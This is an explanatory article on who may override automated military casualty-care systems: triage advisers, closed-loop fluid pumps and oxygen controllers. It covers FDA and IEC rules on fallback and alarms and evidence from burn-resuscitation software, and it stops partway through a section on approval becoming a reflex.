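# Who can override automated casualty care: medics, remote physicians and machines

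## Advice, automatic treatment and the medic's power to refuse

Automated casualty care is the use of software and machines to assess or treat wounded people without a clinician making each decision. In military medicine, it covers both programs that advise a medic which casualty looks worst or how much fluid to give, and devices that measure a patient and change the treatment themselves. Armed forces, chiefly those of the United States, fund research on both because they expect future wars to leave more casualties waiting longer, with fewer people to care for them. A person overrides such a system by rejecting, changing, pausing or stopping what it recommends or does.

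### From injury to surgery

A wounded soldier usually gets first help from the nearest comrade, who can put on a tourniquet. The medic comes next. U.S. Army combat medics train to about the level of a civilian emergency medical technician and also learn the skills needed to treat gunshot and blast wounds. They stop bleeding, open airways, relieve air trapped in the chest, start drips, give some drugs and keep the casualty warm. They follow written protocols and work under medical direction, which is a physician's authority over the care a medic gives. The next level of care is an aid station, often with a physician or physician assistant, followed by a surgical team that can open the chest or abdomen and close the bleeding vessel. Reaching that team matters because hemorrhage causes or contributes to 91 percent of preventable deaths among military casualties before hospital, according to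 figures cited in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* (Rodgers, Berard and colleagues, 2024).

Triage is the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need care and how likely care is to save them. U.S. forces use four categories: immediate, delayed, minimal, and expectant, which is for people so badly hurt that treating them would probably lead to other deaths. The category determines who is treated and evacuated first, and medics repeat the sorting as casualties improve or worsen. Some of these choices have no right answer. Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, presented participants with such choices in simulations in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives one example: whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim.

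Medics in Iraq and Afghanistan often cared for a casualty only briefly. In 2009 the U.S. military adopted a "Golden Hour" standard, which required casualties to reach surgery within 60 minutes of injury. About 92 percent of the wounded survived, by the Army's count, and Military Times' *How US Army combat medics are preparing for an Indo-Pacific fight* (2026) lists the standard among the reasons, along with better training and medicine. But the standard relied on helicopters that could fly more or less freely. Maj. Gen. E. Darrin Cox, who commands Army medical forces in the Pacific, acknowledges in Military Times' *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army's Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (2026) that the distances there may rule it out. Col. Jason Corley, director of the military's blood program, said at a forum in June 2026 that he expects evacuation to take more than 72 hours in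 a large war, according to the Defense Health Agency.

These are planners' expectations, and nobody has measured evacuation times in a Pacific war. The closest evidence comes from Ukraine, where neither side controls the air. Rodgers and colleagues draw on it to predict that casualties will stay near the point of injury for longer and that modern munitions will cause casualties in groups. Lt. Gen. John DeGoes, the surgeon general of the U.S. Air Force, told a professional meeting that medical teams may have to hold patients longer with fewer resources. Those teams are also to be smaller, according to *Top military surgeons general discuss future of military medicine*, an article from DVIDS, the Pentagon's news service.

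The military term for this extended treatment, over hours or days, is prolonged field care. A medic can watch one casualty's blood pressure and keep adjusting a drip, but a medic with five casualties must leave four of them alone at any moment, and a bleeding casualty's needs can change within minutes. Engineers design automated systems for this kind of work, which *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) describes as demanding much attention and little complex judgment. Cox likewise speaks of machines that monitor one patient while the provider treats others.

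### One medic, three casualties

In this invented scene, a medic is caring for three wounded soldiers at night, with no evacuation before morning. Casualty A is bleeding internally from a fragment wound in the torso, where a tourniquet can't be used, and an automatic pump is giving A fluid. Casualty B has a chest injury and is sedated on a ventilator that adjusts its own oxygen. Casualty C is waiting, and a sensor on C's arm sends vital signs to the medic's phone, where software suggests a triage category. A radio link to a physician works some of the time. In reality, these devices are at very different stages of development.

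The software for C is an advisory system, which recommends a triage category or treatment but cannot deliver the treatment. The nearest product with regulatory clearance is APPRAISE-HRI, a U.S. Army phone application that estimates the risk of hemorrhage and leaves the triage category to the medic. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in April 2024, and Innolitics, a medical-software firm, reproduces the agency's letter and summary. A monitor on the casualty sends heart rate and blood pressure to the phone by Bluetooth. Each minute the application runs the readings through a regression model and displays level I (low risk), II (average) or III (high). A move from II to III changes C's care only if the medic acts. The medic may search for a wound that everyone missed, or may judge that pain and fear explain the racing pulse and carry on with B.

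In the validation study of 5,895 American trauma patients in transport or in an emergency department, a first reading of level III was 6.88 times as common among patients with hemorrhage as among those without. The chance that C is bleeding also depends on how common bleeding is among the casualties. If one in ten is bleeding, a level III reading raises the chance for C from 10 percent to about 43. If half are bleeding, as they might be after a blast, it raises the chance from 50 percent to about 87. The display looks the same in both cases, so only the medic, who knows about the blast, can take it into account.

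A's pump is part of a closed-loop controller, a device that measures a body variable and automatically adjusts treatment to hold it at a target. Rodgers and colleagues tested two of these on pigs, and this example uses their settings. A person sets the target, which is a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) of 65 millimeters of mercury (mmHg). The controller receives a reading every 60 seconds. If the reading is 52, it calculates an infusion rate from the shortfall and from how the pressure has been changing, then runs the pump at that rate until new readings change the result. Once the pressure reaches 65, the flow drops to zero. The medic may be kneeling beside C all this time, and A will go on receiving fluid if the medic does nothing.

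B's ventilator runs the same kind of cycle with oxygen. It reads B's blood oxygen saturation from a finger clip and raises or lowers the share of oxygen in the gas B breathes. The target could be 94 percent, plus or minus 2, as in *Automated control of inspired oxygen*, a randomized trial that compared automatic with manual adjustment in ventilated trauma and surgical patients.

Avital and colleagues point out that a system that advises on treatment can use virtually the same algorithm as a closed-loop controller, which delivers treatment automatically. Engineers can turn the first into the second by connecting a sensor and a pump. For example, the Burn Navigator is a commercial program that recommends an hourly fluid rate for people with severe burns, and a nurse or medic sets the drip. Researchers also built a version that took urine output from an automatic meter and controlled the pump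 directly. They tested it on animals, and it never went on sale. In an intermediate arrangement, which Avital and colleagues call "provider-in-loop", the sensor and pump are both in place, but a person must approve the dose before the pump delivers it.

### Ways to refuse, and what refusal leaves open

Rejecting advice is the simplest override. The medic leaves C's category as it was, and the only drawback is that the system may repeat the suggestion a minute later.

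With a controller, the medic has more choices, and their effects last for different lengths of time. The medic can change a dose, for instance by giving A a quick extra volume of fluid, but unless the controller can hold the new rate, it will recalculate at the next reading and undo the change. Changing a target lasts longer. If A also turns out to have a head injury, for which medics aim at a higher blood pressure, the medic can enter a new target that changes every dose that follows, though a mistyped target would also affect them all. Avital and colleagues found that none of the ten fluid systems they reviewed set its own target, so a person always set it.

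Pausing suspends automatic control while the medic moves the casualty or reseats a sensor. The designer decides whether the pump then holds its last rate or stops, and a medic who guesses wrong may not notice for some time. Disconnecting ends automatic control altogether and leads to takeover, the medic's return to manual treatment. The burden of takeover depends on what the medic disconnects. If the medic switches off only the automatic oxygen, B stays on the ventilator at a fixed concentration that somebody must remember to check. If the medic takes B off the ventilator, somebody must squeeze a bag by hand for every breath, which leaves A and C without a medic.

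"Override authority" covers three questions. One is who may countermand the system. The medic is beside the casualty, while the physician on the radio has more training but sees less. If they disagree about A's target, one of them has to prevail.

Systems also differ in what they do by default. A recommend-and-wait system does nothing until a person approves, while an act-unless-vetoed system proceeds unless a person stops it. Advisory systems usually wait for approval and closed-loop controllers usually act unless vetoed, but A's pump could instead display a rate and wait for a tap on the screen.

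Sometimes nobody can respond, because the medic is hurt or busy with another casualty and the radio is jammed. A default that works well for thirty seconds may work badly for an hour. A pump that waits for approval would leave casualty A without fluid all that time, while one that acts unless stopped could keep infusing based on readings from a sensor that has slipped off. Designers partly address this with a fallback mode, which a controller enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control, but this helps only with faults the device can detect. A commander or physician might also use delegation, which means deciding beforehand to let the system decide without case-by-case review.

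A rule can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, "The medic has the final say" establishes who may override a decision, but not what A's pump should do during the ten minutes the medic spends on C's airway.

The power to refuse is useful only if people use it at the right times, and they can make two kinds of error. A missed override is letting a wrong recommendation or action stand, as when the medic accepts a low category for C, who is in fact bleeding. A wrongful override is replacing a right recommendation or action with a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to believe automated output without checking it, leads to missed overrides. Distrust of a machine that has raised too many false alarms can lead to wrongful ones. Both errors are hard to tell from good judgment at the time, because nobody yet knows whether the machine was right.

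### What exists in late 2026

Medics carry digital equipment, but most of it only records and displays information. During an exercise in the Philippines in April and May 2026, a wearable sensor sent vital signs to BATDOK-J, a monitoring and record-keeping program on medics' phones, but neither the sensor nor the program treated patients. DVIDS's *Soldiers test key medical technologies, forge 'constellation of care' in the Philippines* reports that medics could follow several patients at once.

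Advisory systems have gained regulatory clearance faster than they have come into use. In 2022, Avital and colleagues listed two fluid advisers with FDA approval, the Burn Navigator and Acumen AFM. Acumen AFM's makers designed it for surgery, not hemorrhagic shock. APPRAISE-HRI has had clearance since 2024. That year its developers were still looking for companies to license it, according to the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *FDA Clears First AI Software for Hemorrhage Triage of Combat Casualties*, and the same command's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025) still described broader adoption as a future step. Newer triage sensors are at an earlier stage. The Army picked six vendors from 198 submissions and had soldiers try their devices in a mass-casualty exercise in Poland in May 2026. According to Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving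 Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine*, the results would inform a decision, still pending at the time, on whether any of the devices becomes a program with regular funding.

Robots that search for casualties are still at the competition stage. A University of Maryland team won the final of a three-year Pentagon contest in November 2026 with drones and robot dogs that find the wounded and estimate their condition. The casualties were actors and manikins. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that the results appear as colored pins on a tablet, which human responders then act on.

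Automatic oxygen control is the most mature of the closed-loop treatments, at least in hospitals. Several such controllers were already on sale when *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* surveyed the field, and much of the research behind them was on newborns. Its status for military use is less clear. ZOLL Medical makes a ventilator that the FDA has cleared and the U.S. military has approved for transport, but the company's trial protocol lists the self-adjusting oxygen as a software revision to the cleared device. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Mechanical Ventilation*, which appears to date from January 2024, describes closed-loop ventilation as still on its way to FDA clearance. A separate hospital trial with military funding used a Danish device that the FDA had not cleared, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. On this evidence, B's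 ventilator is a real machine in military use, but its automatic oxygen control is still a research feature.

A's pump is the furthest from use in the field. Avital and colleagues recorded no regulatory approval for any of the four systems they classed as meant for hemorrhagic shock. In their pig study, Rodgers and colleagues used ten anesthetized animals and no control group. They imitated blood pressure cuff readings by sampling an arterial catheter once a minute, and an operator stood by to start the controller and switch the infusion from blood to salt solution. University of Pittsburgh researchers have tested a closed-loop system called ReFit on bleeding animals, including during ground and air transport. Its successor, CRUISE, was still a prototype in 2025. Procyk, in *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts*, calls CRUISE semiautonomous and says it is meant to support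 clinicians during resuscitation while leaving the decisions to them.

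## What safety standards require of override and fallback

The maker of casualty A's pump has to build it so that whoever has final authority over it can see what it is doing, stop it and continue treatment by hand. Regulators and standards bodies have already set out much of what that involves. Any arrangement of authority has to fit within their rules, whether it favors the medic, the remote physician or the machine.

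### FDA's recommendations for closed-loop devices

The main American document is FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers both controllers in the three-casualty scene, since FDA's examples include systems that adjust fluid according to blood pressure and ventilators that adjust oxygen according to a saturation reading. The guidance isn't binding. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law, and it decides which recommendations suit its device, but it has to justify that choice when it applies to sell the device.

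FDA doesn't prescribe what a pump should do in fallback mode, after it has detected a fault and stopped automatic control. The agency accepts both fixed delivery and manual control, and notes that a safe response for one group of patients or one setting may not be safe for another. But it recommends that nothing impede the user's ability to take over treatment safely during fallback. A pump that locked its keypad after a fault, or required a service password to reach the rate setting, would go against that recommendation.

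FDA also tells manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time, access to the device's programming, and training. The user has to act before the fault becomes dangerous to the patient. Suppose A can go five minutes without fluid before coming to harm, and the medic needs ten minutes to finish with C's airway. A fallback that stops the pump and sounds an alarm would then be unsafe. The manufacturer would need a different fallback, or evidence that medics can interrupt other treatment in time.

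FDA expects manufacturers to verify that users can make any response a fallback mode requires of them. If the instructions tell users to recognize a developing danger and intervene, the manufacturer should supply test results showing that relying on users to do so is an adequate safeguard. A line in the manual telling the medic to watch the patient is therefore not enough. FDA also warns that simulations may not reveal the errors people make with automation, so some testing may have to take place in real use. This is difficult for a battlefield device because a hospital trial can put the pump on real patients, but its staff will rarely have three casualties each without relief.

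Training should cover the modes a device can switch to by itself, how to leave automatic control, and the signs that the controller is close to failing. FDA suggests that trainees practice with failed automation and missing alerts, so that they experience their own complacency before it hurts anyone. The agency also says makers should consider the hazard of skill degradation, the loss of ability when a machine consistently makes the decisions.

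### Starting, stopping and limiting treatment

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before automatic treatment begins. For A's pump, they might include a target, a believable pressure reading and the amount of fluid A has already received. They keep a medic from starting the controller when it has too little information about the casualty. Exit criteria apply when an automatic mode ends. The device should then give the user the information about the patient and the machine needed to manage the casualty safely.

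FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider hard limits, which are constraints on delivery that the controller cannot exceed. The agency's examples include upper and lower limits, a limit on how fast delivery may change, and a limit on the total given over time. That total should include treatment to which the body has not yet responded. If A's pressure lags behind the fluid, a controller that uses only the latest reading will keep adding fluid and overshoot. For a machine that delivers oxygen and anesthetic gas, FDA gives the example of an oxygen floor of 21 percent, the share in ordinary air.

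Hard limits work when nobody is watching, so they are useful to a medic with three casualties. But a pump can stay below its maximum rate and still treat the wrong problem. FDA asks manufacturers to identify where their device departs from accepted care, and gives the example of a controller that follows a single measurement when clinicians would assess the whole patient. A medic looks at A's skin, breathing and alertness as well as the pressure, so they may have good reason to override a pump that is working as designed.

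### Alarms that a controller can silence

Automatic control can also hide the problem that should prompt an override. Without the pump, A's pressure would fall as the bleeding got worse, and the monitor would sound an alarm. The pump may instead hold the pressure near 65 mmHg by continually increasing the flow, so the alarm doesn't sound. The FDA describes this danger in general terms and recommends that devices display how much they are delivering and have delivered, with alarms where necessary.

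The interface should also warn the user when the device is approaching its safe operating limits or can no longer control the patient's condition. FDA's example is a delivery rate that stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. For A, that would probably mean that the bleeding is too fast for the pump to compensate for. This warning calls for a different response from the medic than a sensor alarm does, because it concerns the casualty's condition rather than the equipment.

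Users also need to know when the mode changes. If A's pump has switched to a fixed rate and the medic believes it is still adjusting to the pressure, the medic will leave A alone for too long. FDA therefore recommends that the device notify the user when it enters fallback or changes mode, and give the reason, the current mode and any information the user needs to intervene.

### What the international standard adds

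The FDA repeatedly refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for closed-loop medical controllers. The current version is Edition 1.2 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), which combines the 2007 text with amendments from 2013 and 2020. The committee had planned a second edition for after 2024, but in June 2026 a standards shop still listed the second amendment, IEC (2020), as the latest.

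The standard's language is firmer than FDA's. "Shall" marks a requirement that a manufacturer must meet to claim compliance. But IEC issues its standards as recommendations, and FDA accepts an equivalent method in place of this standard.

Clause 8.2.2.3, on fallback mode, is among the equipment specifications in the part of the standard on developing the controller, so the choice between stopping A's pump and holding a rate is made at the design stage. A neighboring clause also requires the manufacturer to describe the controller's modes of operation.

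The usability clause, 6.1, as IEC amended it in 2020, concerns whether the user can know the current values of the target, the controller's output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. For A, these are the 65 mmHg target, the pump rate and the latest pressure, plus the heart rate if the algorithm uses it. Someone who can see only the pressure cannot tell whether the casualty has stabilized or the pump is barely maintaining the pressure. Another clause requires a means of logging the same values.

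Clause 6.2 covers alarm systems. FDA pairs it with a separate alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, and concludes from that standard that if a maker relies on an alert to control a risk, the alert counts as an alarm and the maker should evaluate it as one. This would include a small icon on the pump's screen used for that purpose, even if the maker called it a notification.

The standard applies only where the machine controls something it measures in the patient. IEC's examples exclude a ventilator that regulates airway pressure, because that pressure is a property of the breathing circuit rather than the patient. The standard therefore covers the automatic oxygen control on B's ventilator, but may well not cover the pressure control that pushes each breath. IEC also excludes a safety cutoff that stops an opioid drip when the patient's breathing slows. If the pump also restarts the drip by itself,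 it becomes a closed-loop controller and has to meet the standard.

IEC 60601-1-12 covers electrical medical equipment for emergency services outside hospitals, where it must survive knocks, vibration and extreme temperatures. ISO 80601-2-84 covers ventilators for the same environment, and ISO 10651-4 covers the hand-squeezed bag that B would need if the ventilator failed. Manual takeover depends on that bag being within reach, which no feature of the ventilator can guarantee.

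### A disconnected sensor, step by step

FDA gives an example that closely matches A's case, in which a sensor disconnects while a device is automatically delivering a drug. The device may notify the user and switch to an open-loop mode, continuing delivery at a predetermined level without feedback. The following version of this example uses invented figures.

The medic is working on C when A's pressure sensor comes loose. By then the pump has given A 900 milliliters of fluid, and the last pressure reading was 58 mmHg. The controller detects the missing signal, ends automatic control and sets the pump to a fixed 20 milliliters a minute. An alarm sounds. The screen shows that the pressure signal is lost, that the pump is running at a fixed rate, how much fluid A has received and how A's vital signs have changed. It also displays instructions to reconnect the sensor or set a rate by hand.

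The medic hears the alarm but cannot leave C for ten minutes. The fixed rate gives the medic that time, but it delivers 200 milliliters to A however the bleeding changes. That may be far too little if the bleeding has sped up, or more than necessary if it has slowed.

When the medic reaches A, the pressure looks poor, so the medic squeezes in another 250 milliliters from a separate bag before reattaching the sensor. The pump has no record of that bag. FDA recommends that, before automatic control resumes, a device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that its safety constraints still hold. If A's pump has a hard limit of 2,000 milliliters, its own count of 1,100 leaves 900, but the true total is 1,350, which leaves only 650. A medic who skips the prompt unintentionally raises A's limit to 2,250 milliliters.

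The rules require makers to justify a device's fallback but let them choose which fallback to use. FDA says a device "can" use the fixed rate. A pump that instead stopped, alerted the medic to the reason and allowed an easy restart could also satisfy the guidance, if its maker showed that stopping was safe for this kind of patient.

This example is also an easy one because a missing signal is obvious, whereas wrong readings from a slipped sensor may never trigger fallback. In *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, Al-Faruque (2023) reports that, while the guidance was in draft, Medtronic asked FDA to add sensor failure to its list of risks and GE asked it to add calibration drift, the slow loss of accuracy over time. FDA added both and now says that some devices may need to monitor their sensors and switch to a backup sensor or fallback mode when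 one fails.

### Advice with no time to check it

Different rules apply to the software that suggests C's triage category. American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not process medical images or signals from a monitoring system. It must work from medical information and must support a health care professional's decision. Finally, professionals must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

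FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, gives the agency's current interpretation of these criteria. FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. It adds that automation bias grows when people must act urgently, so they may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no advice.

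C's software would almost certainly count as a device. It reads vital signs every minute, and FDA holds that even hourly pulse and oxygen readings form a pattern, and so fail the test on signals, when software analyzes them for signs of deterioration. If the medic typed in a single set of readings instead, the result would probably be the same. Software that uses a radiologist's written findings and admission information to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major center also counts as a device, because FDA considers its output specific and time-critical. The exemption also does not cover software for people who are not health care professionals, such as the comrade who puts on the first tourniquet.

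FDA kept this position in 2026 but changed its legal basis. According to the law firm Covington's analysis of the January 6 version, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency had earlier excluded time-critical software under the criterion on supporting a professional's decision. Critics objected that the statute contained no such limit, and FDA now addresses such software under the criterion on independent review. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes "time critical". Triage of a bleeding casualty clearly is, but reassessment of a stable one six hours later may not be.

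Software classified as a medical device can still be safe and available to medics. APPRAISE-HRI, the Army's hemorrhage application, went through FDA clearance. But FDA's reasoning weakens the idea that advice is harmless because a person can reject it. A medic who has no time to examine a category can make little use of the power to refuse it.

A pump that displays a rate and applies it only after a user taps to confirm does not fit clearly under either guidance. FDA defines a closed-loop device by its automatic adjustments, which suggests that the closed-loop guidance does not cover such a pump. But the agency also discusses devices with varying levels of user involvement. It invites manufacturers who are unsure to ask, and the maker of A's pump would be wise to do so.

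### Rules on AI and the question of rank

FDA says that its closed-loop guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. Manufacturers who use machine learning should discuss their design and test plan with the agency, describe the model and its training, and explain how the patients in the data represent those the device will treat. For example, a company whose controller was trained on data from elderly hospital patients would need to explain how those patients represent young soldiers with fragment wounds before using it on such soldiers. The IEC standard covers neural networks as one type of controller among several, according to IEC's summary of its scope.

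European law is more explicit about override. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state using a stop button or similar procedure. For A's pump, the safe-state requirement matters most, because stopping the fluid may itself be dangerous. The Act's high-risk list includes software for triaging emergency patients. These duties were due to apply to such software from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them and they do not yet apply.

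The Act also excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A triage program built only for an army would not be subject to Article 14. A ventilator also sold to civilian ambulance services would not qualify for the exclusion in that market.

The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department is to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. This is a broad statement of design policy and lacks the detail on takeover that FDA provides. The department's better-known directive on autonomy, 3000.09, concerns weapons and does not cover medical pumps.

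None of these rules gives the medic or the physician priority over the other. FDA comes closest when it tells manufacturers to consider who will operate a device, what training those people will have and how much clinical supervision to expect. Suppose the medic sets A's target at 65 mmHg, and a physician who suspects a head injury raises it to 80 over the radio link. Both are authorized users, and the pump meets every recommendation on alarms, limits and fallback. Its software could still simply accept the latest entry, regardless of which of them made it.

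## The case for advice that waits for the medic's approval

Under recommend-and-wait, casualty A's pump would keep running at its old rate until the medic accepted the recommended rate or entered another. Supporters want this arrangement for triage as well as treatment.

Donham (2023), an Army officer at the U.S. Army War College, reports in his essay *It's Not Just About the Algorithm* that many people who write about military medicine believe AI should inform high-consequence medical decisions but never make them alone. Donham himself calls the question open.

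Some developers also hold this view. At the University of Pittsburgh, Hernando Gómez Danies leads CRUISE (Cardiovascular Resuscitation Using Informed Semi-Closed Loop), the semiautonomous successor to ReFit. CRUISE will take readings from noninvasive monitors as well as the arterial catheter that ReFit relied on. The Pittsburgh researchers have kept a person in the loop even though their automatic system worked in animals. Procyk doesn't say what the clinician will have to approve, or how often. Burn-fluid software, which hospitals have used since 2007, gives better evidence of how this arrangement works.

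### What the medic can add

Supporters argue that the medic sees things that sensors miss. Suppose a burned casualty's fluid rate depends on how much urine he produces. If the catheter tube kinks under his leg, less urine reaches the meter, and software that relies on the meter will recommend more fluid. A medic who lifts the blanket can straighten the tube and leave the rate alone. APPRAISE-HRI, the Army's hemorrhage application, uses heart rate and blood pressure, so it can't take account of a second wound that the medic finds by rolling the casualty over. Vital signs also don't show that the unit has to move in five minutes.

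This argument depends on the medic being there to observe the casualty. While the medic is working on casualty C's airway, the pump's information about casualty A is probably better than the medic's.

The argument about triage would apply even if the sensors missed nothing, because some triage decisions depend on what the medic is trying to achieve. Under the usual rules, the medic treats the most urgent casualties first. Some military authors now propose "situational triage" for large wars, which gives priority to soldiers who can return to duty soonest. If A will die without an hour's treatment and C has a hand wound that needs ten minutes, the medic would treat A first under the usual rules and C first under situational triage.

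Butler, in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, describes triage decisions as ethical ones that involve judgment. He adds that international humanitarian law seems to favor medical need, though its rules contradict one another in places. Butler is writing about people, but his point also applies to software. A program can estimate each casualty's chance of survival, but its ranking also reflects somebody's choice between meeting medical need and preserving fighting strength. Donham wants users to be able to adjust how much risk a triage algorithm accepts, so that commanders can preserve fighting strength when they have to. If the program recommends and waits, the medic can at least notice that its priority doesn't suit the situation and refuse the ranking. Butler also concedes that the people making these decisions may lack training for them, so this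 argument supports giving medics authority more than it supports relying on their accuracy.

Supporters also want a named person to be responsible for each decision. Suppose the software suggests that casualty C can wait, and C dies of internal bleeding. Donham asks whether the commander, the service member, the Defense Health Agency or the Defense Department would be responsible, and says the military has not fully thought through these questions. Under recommend-and-wait, the medic who accepted the suggestion made the decision, and a log can record when they accepted it. But holding the medic responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to decide otherwise. Donham gives the example of an isolated junior medic who is overwhelmed by casualties and defers to the algorithm.

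### Burn fluids, hour by hour

Severe burns make fluid leak from the blood vessels into the surrounding tissue. Replacing too little of it leaves the patient in shock, while replacing too much can cause dangerous swelling and a build-up of pressure in the abdomen. Clinicians usually judge the dose by urine output, aiming for 30 to 50 milliliters an hour in adults, and adjust the drip every hour for a day or two.

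Army researchers built software to recommend each adjustment to a patient's fluid rate and began using it in their burn intensive care unit in November 2007. Salinas, Chung and colleagues report in *Computerized decision support system improves fluid resuscitation following severe burns* that the starting rate was 10 milliliters an hour for each percent of the body surface burned, plus 100 for every 10 kilograms of body weight above 80. A 90-kilogram soldier with burns over 40 percent of his body would start at 500 milliliters an hour.

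Every hour or half hour, the software prompted the user to enter the fluid given and the urine collected. It then fitted a straight line through the last three urine readings to project the next one, and used that projection in its calculation. If the readings were 60, 50 and 40, it would use 30, even though the last reading was at its target of 40. Changes became smaller as the projection approached the target.

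The software showed the recommended rate beside a graph of past fluids and urine output, with urine readings in green when on target, yellow when low and red when high. It also gave a spoken and visual warning when the patient had received 200 milliliters per kilogram in 24 hours, which for this soldier would be 18 liters. Users set the pump by hand if they followed the advice and had to enter a reason if they declined it. Recommendations outside the unit's normal guidelines needed approval from a licensed provider.

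Salinas and colleagues compared 32 patients treated with the software with 38 earlier patients. Average fluid over the first 48 hours fell from 26.3 to 15.6 liters, and deaths fell from 44 to 29 percent. The software can't account for all of this difference, because the later patients had already received less fluid before they reached the unit, and other aspects of care may have changed between the two periods. The analysis also left out 34 of the 66 patients treated with the software. They had less than 24 hours of recommendations, some because they died or had complications. Six of the nine authors had a patent pending on the invention.

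Even with the software, urine output was on target only 31 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent before. On average, users gave more fluid than the software recommended. This fits an earlier finding by Cancio and colleagues, described in the review *Burn Resuscitation*, that clinicians were less likely to reduce fluids when urine output was high than to increase them when it was low. Urine output was on target more often when users stayed within 100 milliliters an hour of the advice. But the larger departures weren't necessarily mistakes, since clinicians may have departed most from the advice with the patients who were hardest to treat.

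The same problem affects a later study of the Burn Navigator, the commercial product based on this software. Rizzo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Results of the American Burn Association Observational Multicenter Evaluation*, counted clinicians as following the advice if they stayed within 20 milliliters of the hourly recommendation at least 83 percent of the time, or about 20 hours in 24. Patients whose clinicians followed the advice had less burn shock. But clinicians also have good reason to abandon the recommended rate when a patient is slipping into shock.

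In a study of 66 consecutive patients at an Arizona burn center, users followed the advice of a newer program, BIRDS, 87 percent of the time (Richerbach, Islas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of a Novel Decision Support System (BIRDS)*). Urine output was in the target range in only 20 percent of hours, but its average was less than half the center's historical figure, which suggests that patients were getting less excess fluid. So users can follow advice closely, and care can improve, even while patients are off target most of the time.

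Clinicians also influence treatment before they approve anything, because the Burn Navigator's user chooses the formula that sets the starting rate. *Higher Initial Formula for Resuscitation After Severe Burn Injury* reports that, over 24 hours, patients who started on the highest formula received an average of 5.2 milliliters of fluid per kilogram for each percent of the body burned, while those who started on the lowest received 3.9. For the 90-kilogram soldier, that would be about 18.7 liters compared with 14 liters. A medic who carefully reviews each hourly rate may still be working from a questionable starting formula.

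Most physicians were not comfortable with a fully closed loop, according to the review *Pediatric burn resuscitation*, and this is partly why burn software was developed to give advice they could accept or reject. Yet the closed loop had kept urine output from falling below target more reliably than technicians had. The American Burn Association makes only a weak recommendation that clinicians consider the advisory software, according to Cartotto (2023), in *American Burn Association Clinical Practice Guidelines on Burn Shock Resuscitation*. That recommendation covers whether to use the software, not whether machines must always wait for approval.

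Nearly all of this evidence comes from specialist burn units. Belmont Medical Technologies' *Burn Navigator* page advertises a rugged tablet version for combat casualty care, but a medic would have far less experience than a burn specialist to draw on when judging its advice. In *The Battle of the Titans*, Rizzo, Coates and colleagues (2022) studied 285 patients at five burn centers and called for research on the battlefield and in hospitals that seldom treat burns.

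Approval also takes work. Coates, Rizzo and colleagues (2022), in *Nursing Documentation Variability Among Burn Centers Using the Burn Navigator*, note that nurses had to enter data in both the Burn Navigator and the medical record. Belmont now offers an optional link between the two, but a medic without that link would have to enter the data while caring for other casualties.

### A hemorrhage warning that gives no orders

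APPRAISE-HRI is less demanding for the medic because it never proposes a treatment. Its screen shows the casualty's risk level next to the vital signs used to calculate it. Lagasse (2024) explains in *Vital Signs* that, before calculating the level, the system discards unreliable readings, such as the impossible jumps in heart rate that researchers found in air-ambulance data. APPRAISE-HRI can sort casualties by risk within 10 minutes, according to the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command.

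The FDA cleared the application to provide "situational awareness", not to diagnose or direct treatment. The medic therefore gives approval by acting on the application's level, perhaps examining C before B or asking for C to leave on the first helicopter.

The validation results show why a medic should think before acting on the first reading. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 261 of the 543 patients with hemorrhage had a first reading of level III, the highest risk, while 257 were at level II and 25 at level I. Of the 635 patients at level III, 374 did not have hemorrhage. A system that set evacuation priority from the first reading alone would have prioritized those 374 patients over the 282 with hemorrhage who had lower readings.

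The researchers ran the software on recorded vital signs, so no medic saw the level while treating these patients. The study therefore can't show how often medics would have followed the software, whether they would have done better, or whether it would have helped anyone survive. An earlier version was also tested on its predictions, but during actual transport of patients to three Boston hospitals. It identified 78 percent of those who needed massive transfusion and correctly ruled out 90 percent of those who didn't, according to the U.S. Army's *BHSAI Develops System to Identify Patients with Severe Bleeding During Transport*. *Enhancing the clinical relevance of haemorrhage prediction models in trauma* argues that developers still have to show that such models are usable in the field and, above all, that they improve outcomes for patients.

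The validation was also weaker for penetrating injuries, which include bullet and fragment wounds like A's. A high reading was a less reliable sign of hemorrhage in these patients, mainly because the study had few of them. Army medics who tried the application found it easy to use and interpreted its display correctly. But a medic who understands what level III means may still not know whether the reading is right for a particular casualty.

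### When approval becomes a reflex

The main objection to recommend-and-wait is that people may approve recommendations without reviewing them. A medic who has accepted twenty sensible fluid rates has little reason to study the twenty-first. The log records the same tap whether the medic examined the casualty or only wanted to clear the screen. The 87 percent figure for BIRDS is therefore hard to interpret, because it could reflect good advice, careful checking or habit.

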